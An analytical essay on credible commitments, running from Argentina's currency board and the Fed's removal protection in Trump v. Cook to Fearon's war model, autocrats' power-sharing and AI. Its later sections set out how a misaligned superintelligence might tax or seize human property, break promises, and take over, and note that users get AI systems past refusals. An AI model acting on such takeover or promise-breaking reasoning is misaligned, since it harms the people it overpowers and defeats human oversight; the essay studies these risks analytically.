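Argentina tried a stricter limit. Prices there rose by more than 1,300% during 1990. In 1991 Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which fixed the currency to the US dollar, at one peso to the dollar from the start of 1992. Under this arrangement, called a *currency board*, the central bank had to back the pesos it issued with reserves, mostly foreign currency, so it could not simply print money for the government. By 1996 inflation was close to zero.

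People never fully believed that the law would last. Banks usually paid more interest on peso deposits than on dollar deposits, even though the law made pesos and dollars interchangeable. The extra interest compensated depositors for the risk of a devaluation.

A recession began in 1998, and Argentina could neither devalue nor print money to soften it. Unemployment had reached about 18% by late 2001. The rule had no exemption for a slump, so keeping it became more painful every year. Rogoff's banker who cares only about inflation would likewise make no exception for a slump.

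In April 2001 Argentina's president removed the head of the central bank, who opposed the economy minister's plans to loosen the rules. That September a new law declared bank deposits untouchable. In December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, and the president resigned amid riots. In January 2002 Congress passed an emergency law that ended the promised fixed rate.

The new government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, so a $1,000 deposit became 1,400 pesos. Within months a dollar cost about 3.50 pesos, which made the deposit worth about $400 before an adjustment for inflation.

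Depositors sued and at first won. In February 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the freeze on deposits, and members of Congress responded by starting impeachment proceedings against the judges. In March 2003 the court ruled against the conversion of one province's deposits. President Néstor Kirchner, who took office that May, pushed several judges out, and in October 2004 a court with new members upheld the conversion.

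Argentina had promised depositors their dollars by statute, and its judges were willing to enforce the promise. But the elected branches could change the statute within days and the court within two years. They did not do so in the 1990s because the fixed rate was popular and breaking it would have been ruinous, since so many families and firms owed dollars.

Argentina's central bank was again independent in law after the crisis. In January 2010 its president, Martín Redrado, refused to hand over $6.6 billion of reserves to pay government debt. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner fired him by decree, and a judge reinstated him the next day. He resigned before the end of the month. In 2012 Congress widened the bank's power to lend to the treasury.

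### The Federal Reserve's protection

American central banks have a mixed record of survival, which Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that it became almost worthless. Congress then bound itself by chartering a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. Two national banks followed. Congress let the first one's charter expire in 1811. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson, who disliked a bank he could not control, vetoed a bill to extend the second one's charter. He could then wait for the charter to expire instead of dismissing the bank's directors.

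Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The exact meaning of that phrase was unclear because no president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's first 111 years.

On 20 August 2025 a housing official accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. President Donald Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour, and five days later he announced that he was firing her. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. Trump had been demanding much lower interest rates. Replacing Cook could give his appointees a majority on the Fed's board, according to *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman 2026).

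Investors reacted mildly. Yields on short-term government bonds fell and those on long-term bonds rose by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, as they would if investors expected lower interest rates soon and more inflation later. A month earlier, reports that Trump was about to fire the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, had pushed the dollar down and long-term yields up until Trump denied the reports within about an hour. These movements were small compared with the fall of the lira, perhaps because investors trusted the courts to stop him, or because they thought one governor made little difference.

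The Supreme Court decided Cook's case on 29 June 2026, together with one about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the commission without giving any of the reasons the statute required. A unanimous court had upheld that statute in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress relied on the ruling when it set up other independent agencies.

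In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must answer to voters for how his subordinates use it and so must be able to remove them at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of agencies at will.

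Slaughter's case shows one risk of relying on a court's reading of the law. Congress gave these agencies broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Six justices removed that limit and left the powers in place. Congress could take the powers back by statute, but the president could veto the bill, and Justice Neil Gorsuch expects that he would. Overriding the veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

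The court voted five to four to treat the Fed differently. The government argued that judges could not review the president's reasons for firing Cook, that any concern about her integrity was enough to fire her, and that a court could not keep her in office while she sued. Roberts answered that accepting any of these arguments would in practice let presidents fire governors at will.

He did not fully define "cause", but he set what he called a "substantial threshold". Judges should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows unfitness or is being used as an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable. Cook lost her argument that conduct before she took office could never count.

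She won because Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to reply. A short written exchange could satisfy that requirement. Roberts added in a footnote that the president was free to try again.

The majority also held that the Fed's protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. Roberts based the exception on history, arguing that the Fed follows in the tradition of the first two national banks. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that those banks had no regulatory power over the economy, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it.

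The history is a weak basis for treating the Fed so differently, and the opinions suggest another reason, which is fear of economic damage. Roberts did not want to cast doubt on one of the world's most important financial institutions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that even temporary uncertainty could cause economic turmoil. They were the only justices in the majority in both cases. The Fed's protection may therefore be more secure than the legal argument for it would suggest, because judges can see how much damage removing it would do. Only Thomas would have declared the protection unconstitutional. The other three dissenters objected mainly that the court was deciding too much too early.

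Still, the court had discarded a unanimous precedent that morning, so a later court could discard this ruling too. In *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (Rugaber, 2026), Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, said the Fed's independence had survived but was less robust than before because it now stood alone.

Roberts wrote that any change to the Fed's protection must come from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could list the permitted causes for removal, specify how hearings should work or abolish the protection. If the president's party held both chambers and wanted lower interest rates, it could use an ordinary statute to do what the court refused to do, though opponents in the Senate could try to block it.

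### The second attempt

Trump wrote on the day of the ruling that he would act immediately. By early August, the administration had renewed its effort to fire Cook, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). In October, Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and ordered Cook to attend a White House hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Roberts had mentioned a committee of the same name that President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two officials.

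The committee's three members were Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he had appointed to lead another agency; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. All three owed their positions to Trump, who had already tried to fire Cook. In early November, lawyers for both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026).

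The White House then moved the hearing to 14 December. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said she would not take part. He called the committee a façade for a decision that Trump had already made. The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her. Lowell said she would consider attending if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). If Trump fires her again, judges will have to decide whether the alleged fraud meets the threshold that Roberts only partly defined.

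Fed officials who resist the president now suffer for it even when they keep their jobs. Cook has spent more than a year defending herself. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell and ended it in April 2026, shortly before his term as chairman expired. Roberts wrote that a governor who could be fired on a pretext would think about that risk when deciding how to vote. An investigation that ends without charges can influence votes in a similar way, and protection from dismissal does not prevent that.

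Erdoğan could replace a governor overnight, and Argentina's Congress ended the currency board in a single weekend. The US courts have nevertheless slowed Trump's attempt to remove Cook, which had lasted more than 15 months by early December 2026. That is longer than a one-year wage agreement, so by Rogoff's argument about slow legislatures, the delay can reduce the temptation to create surprise inflation even if Trump eventually wins.

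## Promises made before a large gain in power

William III kept his bargain with Parliament while he needed its money for war. A ruler who expects to need nobody next year is harder to trust, however sincere he is today, because the people who could punish him are about to lose that power. They can see this too, so they may move against him first.

### Why the weaker side may fight now

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how two states can go to war even though both know of a peaceful deal that would leave them better off. No court can enforce the deal, so a state that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise to forgo what it will soon be able to take.

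Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year, and each has a discount factor of 0.9. The territory is worth 1,000 today, counting this year's income. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that value, and the winner would take the remaining 800. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 800, or 560, and the rising state can expect 240. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave the declining state 60 a year, worth 600, and the rising state 40 a year, worth 400. But next year the rising state could expect 560 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 400.

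The rising state can credibly offer at most all of this year's income, which is 100, and whatever is left from next year on after it takes its 560. That leaves 440, which is worth 396 today. The declining state would get 496 by waiting and 560 by attacking, so it attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this. Let *T* be the total to be shared, *D* what the declining state can expect from fighting now, and *R* and *R′* what the rising state can expect from fighting now and next year. With a discount factor of *d*, the two sides fight if

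*d* × *R′* − *R* > *T* − (*R* + *D*).

The left side measures the shift in power, which in the example is 0.9 × 560 − 240 = 264. The right side is what war would destroy, here 200. Powell finds the same condition behind several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars.

A slower shift is less dangerous. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by 10 points a year and reached 70% after four years, it could give the declining state the whole income for those four years and take 56 a year afterwards. The declining state would then get about 633 by waiting, so it would not attack.

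In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen without either state misjudging the other or wanting conquest for its own sake. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised to limit its pressure on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that fear of Russia's growing power caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. But the fear did make them more willing to risk being wrong about that.

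A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. If the state in the example could limit its future chance of winning to 60%, its rival would get 568 by waiting, so it would not attack. The rising state would get 432, compared with the 240 it could expect from war. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

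### Autocrats who start out weak

A new dictator may be in the same position as the rising state. His allies could remove him now, but they may not be able to once he has secured the army and the treasury. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that such a leader can keep their support by giving them posts that will make them stronger later.

In her model, a leader and a group of powerful allies divide an income of 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps all income from then on, but the fight destroys 10% of it. The allies' chance of overthrowing the leader varies evenly between zero and 90%, so it averages 45%.

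Suppose the chance is 85% in the first period. Rebelling is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 1.53, to the allies. The leader can give them all of this period's income, and they can expect 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, in the next. That comes to 1.41, so they would rebel.

To stop the allies, the leader shares enough power that their chance in the second period can't fall below about 28%. This raises their average chance in that period to 59% and makes staying loyal worth 1.53 to them. The leader keeps 0.47, compared with 0.27 from a fight. If the allies' first-period chance had been below 78%, money alone would have been enough, and the leader would have shared no power. For the same danger today, a leader has to share more power if the allies expect the leader to be strong later.

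Meng thinks posts such as vice president or defence minister restrain a leader because they give their holders money, followers and public standing. If the leader cheats others, they can rally around one of these people. A party or legislature that only applauds the leader doesn't restrain him. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that autocracies had legislatures 85% of the time between 1946 and 2008, yet 44% of their leadership changes were not peaceful.

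She contrasts two presidents who took office in 1960. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon was unpopular, and many people saw him as a collaborator with the French colonial authorities. He gave cabinet posts to leaders from other regions and ethnic groups, often at the expense of his own. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a hero of the independence movement and had few serious rivals. He relied on French officials, kept prominent politicians out of important posts and left the vice presidency vacant for most of his rule.

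Meng's data cover 46 African countries from 1960 to 2010. According to Wescott's (2021) review of *Constraining Dictatorship*, the data show that leaders who started out weak had to limit their own power, while strong ones could rule as they pleased. Meng reports that weak leaders who accepted limits faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who did not.

Sharman challenges part of this. Using data from 103 countries, he estimated the risk of a coup each year and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high, perhaps because a frightened leader doesn't want to create an obvious replacement. Both findings could be true, since Meng looks at a leader's strength on taking office, and coup risk can change from year to year. But Sharman's result makes it doubtful that weakness generally leads rulers to share power.

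### After the weakness has passed

In Meng's model, the leader has no chance to take the posts back between the two periods, so the model doesn't test whether these limits last. She writes that researchers have paid little attention to how leaders remove limits on themselves.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Wescott reports that African leaders usually adopted succession rules in their first year and that the rules typically stayed in force. Meng found in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that regimes naming the vice president as successor were more likely to change leaders peacefully. When President John Magufuli of Tanzania died in 2021, his vice president took over, as the constitution required. In Guinea, which had no clear succession rule, the army seized power after Ahmed Sékou Touré died in 1984.

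Tanzania, however, fits the theory poorly. Its limits date from the rule of Julius Nyerere, a popular founding president. Wescott lists founding fathers among the strong leaders, so the limits probably did not come about because Nyerere was weak.

A rule can also remain in law after it has stopped restraining anyone. Ahidjo's opponents lost their posts, which suggests he still controlled who held them. He retired in 1982, and his prime minister, Paul Biya, succeeded him under the constitution. Cameroon adopted presidential term limits in 1996, but parliament abolished them in 2008, and Biya stayed in office.

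Surviving a challenge can give a leader both a reason and an opportunity to take power back. In research by Timoneda on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, leaders rapidly concentrated power at their allies' expense after failed coups. Failed assassinations and new civil wars, which come from outside the regime, did not have this effect.

Limits that rulers accept while they are weak are therefore most likely to last if they leave other people strong enough to defend them. The whole country acting together could have removed any of these presidents, even at the height of his power.

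### If AI gave one state overwhelming power

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reduce that risk by convincing rival states that it would not destroy them. They imagine that AI has given the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but rivals who feared it might still start a war to prevent it.

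Patell and Guest describe two main difficulties. The first is the *power shift problem*: an actor that makes a promise while constrained may not keep it after becoming much stronger. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and less dependent on others.

The second difficulty, called the *type shift problem*, is that a government's intentions may change. Voters may choose new leaders, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. Suppose a rival would lose 20 by fighting now and 100 if the United States later destroyed it. Even if the rival is sure that today's American government is peaceful, it will hold off only if it thinks the chance of such a change is 20% or less.

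Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help. Suppose that the United States would also lose 20 from a war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any payment too large for the aggressive government would also be too large for the restrained one, so rivals can't take a payment as evidence of restraint. Payments spread over many years fail for the same reason if the government owes them however it behaves.

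A penalty that a government faces only if it breaks its word can make its promise believable. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive government will keep the promise, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Damage to a country's reputation is a familiar example, but Patell and Guest doubt it would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it. A dominant United States might also no longer need other states' trust. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one.

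Congress could make an attack politically harder by demanding a say beforehand, but it would have to word the law carefully. A bill introduced in 2014 applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with weapons developed by AI might involve no soldiers and end within a week.

### Assets the United States could lose

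Patell and Guest find it more promising for the United States to put valuable assets under someone else's control and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. This resembles the old exchange of hostages. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the United States, but the assets have to be worth more than an aggressive government would gain from dominance.

If the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. To avoid this, it could keep many AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the United States could get the assets back only some years after it reached an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

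Economic growth makes it hard to decide how much to pledge. Assets worth 5% of national income today would be worth 0.5% if the economy grew tenfold and their value stayed the same. The United States could pledge more assets as its economy grew, or pledge things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. It might also take the assets back by force. The holder could prevent this by destroying them as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike the holder and the rival at the same time.

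The penalty could also be automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic switch can't be bribed, but someone could trigger it with false signals, and a false alarm would weaken a country that had kept its promise.

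### Making the attack impossible

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals, whatever its leaders later wanted. One example is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler one is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Rivals would have to be confident that nobody could remove the restriction or fool the sensors. They would also need to know that the United States had no large stock of weapons without the restriction.

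The United States could also try to build the guarantee into its AI systems. It could keep them from acquiring dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or train them to refuse such work even when the government asked for it. Preventing the abilities would take deliberate effort, because they may develop as a system becomes more generally capable. Developers also can't yet make refusals reliable, and users have often got AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent.

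Even if the guarantee worked, rivals would have trouble verifying it. They would have to check the systems they knew about without learning how to build them, since the United States would want to keep that secret. They would also have to make sure the United States had no hidden systems, perhaps by tracking large numbers of chips inside the country. They would have to check each system more than once, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

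Successor systems create another problem, because an AI system that keeps to the guarantee might help build one that doesn't. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee. That would be very hard to achieve, and dangerous if it succeeded, since people might be unable to correct a mistake in the original rule. (The same doubt applies to an AI system's promise about its own behaviour after it has become more capable.)

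Useful research could also defeat the guarantee. A system might refuse to design weapons but discover a new material or energy source that engineers could turn into a weapon. Preventing this could mean giving up much of the science people wanted the AI for.

### How certain rivals are

Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be hard to make if rivals were sure that the United States would gain overwhelming power and want to destroy them. It might still be possible with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They think it would be easier in the more realistic case, where rivals are unsure about both American power and American intent.

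Suppose the rival will hold off if it puts its chance of destruction at 20% or less. If American dominance is certain, the United States has to persuade the rival that there is at most a 20% chance a dominant United States would destroy it. If the rival thinks dominance is only 40% likely, it will hold off even if it puts that chance at 50%, because its overall chance of destruction is still 20%. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the limits need to last only until then.

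This is a better argument that war is avoidable than that the United States would keep its promise. If the United States did become dominant, its rivals' earlier doubts that they would need the promise would not make it any more binding. Those doubts could also fade as AI improved, so measures that reassure rivals now might stop working just before the shift in power.

### Promises to AI systems

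AI developers are now the stronger side when they make promises to their own systems. A developer might want a system to admit that its goals differ from the intended ones, and offer in return to preserve it or to spend money on something it wants. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A system can't sue over a broken promise, and its developer controls its training and much of the information it receives. The system also has reason to doubt any offer, because developers often test AI systems with invented scenarios. A developer could make its offer more believable by giving the money in advance to independent trustees with a legal duty to spend it as agreed, though the system would still need a way to check that the trustees existed.

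## Whether a superintelligence without rivals would gain from limiting itself

AI systems now have to trust their developers, but if there were a *unitary superintelligence*, its developers would have to trust it. A unitary superintelligence is one that faces no rival, whether it is a single system or many copies acting on one set of goals. It could take whatever it wanted, so it would have a selfish reason to limit itself only if it wanted something people wouldn't produce while they were afraid of it.

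The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that a superintelligence without rivals might gain from limiting itself. He assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants only to make, say, as many paperclips as possible, for which it needs zinc that humans own. He then weakens the humans' position step by step.

### Punishing it or leaving it

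At first, humans can still punish the AI for stealing, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. They will do so only if punishing it costs them less than accepting the theft. Suppose the AI could steal zinc from them, and the theft would cost them 50. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 30, they would do it, so the AI buys its zinc at the market price. If it would cost them 70, they would not, so the AI steals the zinc.

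Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes everything. A patient AI therefore takes less, to keep them from leaving. This works only if the rivals don't collude and at least one of them would treat newcomers better.

### Taxing or seizing

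A single AI that controls everyone faces no risk of people leaving. Thompson thinks it would behave like Olson's stationary bandit, who protects production because he takes a share of it every year.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything once, and *T* what it collects each year if it only taxes. After a seizure, people have little reason to produce, so it can take only *s* in each later year. With a discount factor of *d*, taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*), and seizing is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that the AI taxes if

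*T* ≥ (1 − *d*)*S* + *ds*, or *d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 400 from taxing and 190 from seizing.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to gain from limiting itself, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against designing AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested to make them less likely to seek power. If such a system became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to take less now so that more remained later.

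A long life doesn't guarantee patience, though. If the AI could double its stock of machines every year, 100 machines now would be worth as much to it as 200 next year, so it would act as if its discount factor were 0.5, and it would seize. The incentive to seize is weaker if growth will eventually reach a fixed limit and the AI cares mostly about the final total, since it would then lose little from a short delay.

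Even a patient AI might leave people badly off, because it would take as much as it could without discouraging them from working. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. The model also doesn't determine how many people the AI would keep. If two billion people could produce all the zinc it wanted, it would have no reason to look after the rest.

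### Why it might tie its own hands

Thompson suggests that such an AI might go further and accept a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share, or due process before it takes anyone's property. People who felt safer would invest more, so the AI would have more to tax.

He gives no figures for this, but his rule shows when the AI would need a limit it couldn't break. Suppose people would open new mines if they trusted a cap, raising the AI's yearly tax from 40 to 60 and what it could seize from 100 to 200. The threshold would rise to 140/190, or about 0.74, so an AI with a discount factor of 0.7, which would have taxed people before, would now wait for them to finish the mines and then seize everything. People would foresee this and not build. If the AI could make the cap unbreakable, they would open the mines, and its income would be worth 200 to it instead of 133.

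An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the cap voluntarily. But people would still have to know how patient it was, and they might not be able to check.

### Refusing to produce

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Humans move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI will take it all, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI can get more only by paying in advance. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

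The AI will pay humans for the zinc if it is patient enough. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to it on delivery, net of the payment, and it could gain 40 now by ignoring humans and doing something else. It pays if its discount factor over the waiting period is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves humans alone, and they live at subsistence level.

In the model, the AI can't take back its payment or force people to work, although it is supposed to be strong enough to do both. Paying in advance might still work if the payment is something people use up immediately, such as food. But refusing to work is a weak threat against an AI that can force people to work.

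Thompson concludes that humans lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. All his cases of restraint through trade or taxation also require the AI to want something that humans produce.

### When machines can do the work

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans living under a superintelligence to bees. People could wipe out bees but have a selfish reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. That reason would disappear if people found a cheaper way to pollinate, much as medieval lenders lost their protection when kings found other sources of money.

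Suppose machines replace most human work, so that *T* falls to 5 and *s* to 4. Humans still own land, buildings and materials, so *S* stays at 100. The threshold rises to 95/96, or about 0.99. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would now get 50 from taxing and 136 from seizing. It would also have little reason to bind itself, because even a cap that doubled what it collected from people would gain it only 5 a year.

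An extremely patient AI would still choose to tax. But Thompson's *s* includes only what the AI can later take from humans, and the AI could also put its own machines on the land it had seized. If that raised its later income to 20 a year, seizing would bring it more than taxing this year and in every later year.

| Situation | *S* | *T* | *s* | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
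| Humans do most of the work | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| A cap encourages new mines | 200 | 60 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Machines do most of the work | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0.99 |
| The AI also uses the seized land | 100 | 5 | 20 | None is high enough |

Thompson replies that humans would keep a *comparative advantage*, meaning that they could do some work while giving up less other work than the AI would. Suppose the AI could use an hour of computing to produce either 10 units of zinc or an engineering design worth 100. Even if humans mine zinc much more slowly, the AI does better by leaving the mining to them and working on the design.

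This is a good argument while computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, far fewer than the world's human workers. But the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models. Epoch AI also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

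Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a competitive economy in which computing power keeps growing. No employer would pay a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the same job, so wages would stop rising while output continued to grow. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the higher figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^27. Once machines reached 10^30, human work would account for less than 1% of the economy's total computing power.

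Restrepo's workers still earn something, and together they earn more than before. But he assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and he thinks AI would help expand the supply of others, such as land and energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is less optimistic about the long run, when he expects technological progress to slow. AI systems could then push up the price of land until a person's wages no longer bought enough food. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett points out that people could also live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But a superintelligence that could seize their property could also take those away.

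Comparative advantage means only that both sides can gain from trading. It doesn't guarantee that humans will gain enough to live on, or that the AI will gain more from trading with them than from taking their land. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but not always enough to cover the price of their hay.

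Physical work might keep humans useful for longer. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which machines can do all mental work after 11.5 years but can't do all physical work until about year 92. In between, human workers earn about half of all income. If machines could never do some essential physical job, workers would permanently keep a share of income.

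The 92 years come from Bara's assumptions that computing power must grow 100-million-fold and will grow about 22% a year. If the cost of automating physical work instead fell 13-fold a year, the same gap would close in about seven years. Epoch AI's figures don't cover physical work, so the 13-fold rate only illustrates how much the delay depends on the assumed rate.

People may also prefer some things to come from other people, and may want human judgement in moral decisions. *What will remain for people to do* lists both among the reasons paid work might survive. These preferences could keep humans trading with one another, but an AI that wanted only paperclips would have neither.

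Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans might bribe it to stop. But they would have to offer something the AI valued, and the AI would have to prefer earning the bribe to seizing it.

### Honour and slight kindness

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would have neither a sense of honour nor a practical reason to keep its word. They imagine an AI that humans can still shut down. It promises that if they let it become superintelligent, it will spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future humans would like.

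People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by the value of a good reputation among people who deal with one another repeatedly. The benefits of a reputation come late, so evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct to cheat only when it was safe. They doubt that AI training would produce the same general dislike. People also often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side. Europeans, for example, broke some of their treaties with Native Americans once those peoples could no longer resist.

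This is a reason to think honour isn't inevitable, but developers might still train an AI to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such training to fail as the system becomes superintelligent. They also doubt that a young AI's sincere promise would bind it once it matured, just as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

*Honorable AI* describes a more hopeful case, in which an AI never lies and can commit itself to a future action. People offer to release it and let it have half the universe if it promises to stop all other attempts to build such AI for a thousand years. The AI prefers this deal to staying confined but can't lie to get it, so it first makes itself into an AI that will keep the promise, and then says yes.

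An AI like this would have a reason to bind itself even if humans were useless to it afterwards, because it would be doing so in exchange for its release. The note argues that such honesty is a more natural trait than detailed human values or a willingness to accept correction. But it also says that nobody yet knows how to build an honourable AI, and that most people would probably not keep such a promise to aliens.

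The practical half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is harder to answer. Humans couldn't punish the AI once it was superintelligent. They also can't tell in advance which AIs will keep their word, so they treat honest and dishonest ones alike, as *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?* points out. An AI with no sense of honour therefore gains nothing by being trustworthy. Thompson could reply that it would gain the taxes it could collect later, but it comes out ahead only if human output is worth more to it than what it could get by taking everything.

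Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so took few of its resources. An AI that used all the Sun's energy would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that the AI would need some motive, but thinks a tiny one would often be enough. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. It might care about people slightly because of its training, or expect aliens who cared about them to reward it for keeping them alive. He thinks there is about a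 70% chance that such a small motive exists and is sufficient.

Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, partly because the takeover could kill many. His figures are guesses, and one commenter put the chance that such AIs would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. An AI that was only slightly kind would also have little reason to limit itself. It could keep people alive in shelters while it destroyed the rest of the natural world, and it wouldn't need them to trust it.

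### An AI that values human welfare

Thompson's AI counts only its share of what people produce as a benefit. An AI that valued people's welfare would count everything they gained, so it would have reason to help them even if machines did all the work.

A superintelligence without rivals could still have trouble being believed, as a benevolent government does when it promises not to help people who build on a flood plain. Suppose the AI promises never to force treatment on anyone who admits to a dangerous drug habit. It estimates that advice would do such a person 5 units of good and forced treatment 8, so once someone admits to a habit, it will want to force treatment. People who dread this stay silent and get no help. By giving up the power to force treatment, the AI could do each of them 5 units of good instead of none.

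This works only if the AI needs people to tell it about the habit. A superintelligence that could infer the habit from their shopping or how they typed would gain less from the promise.

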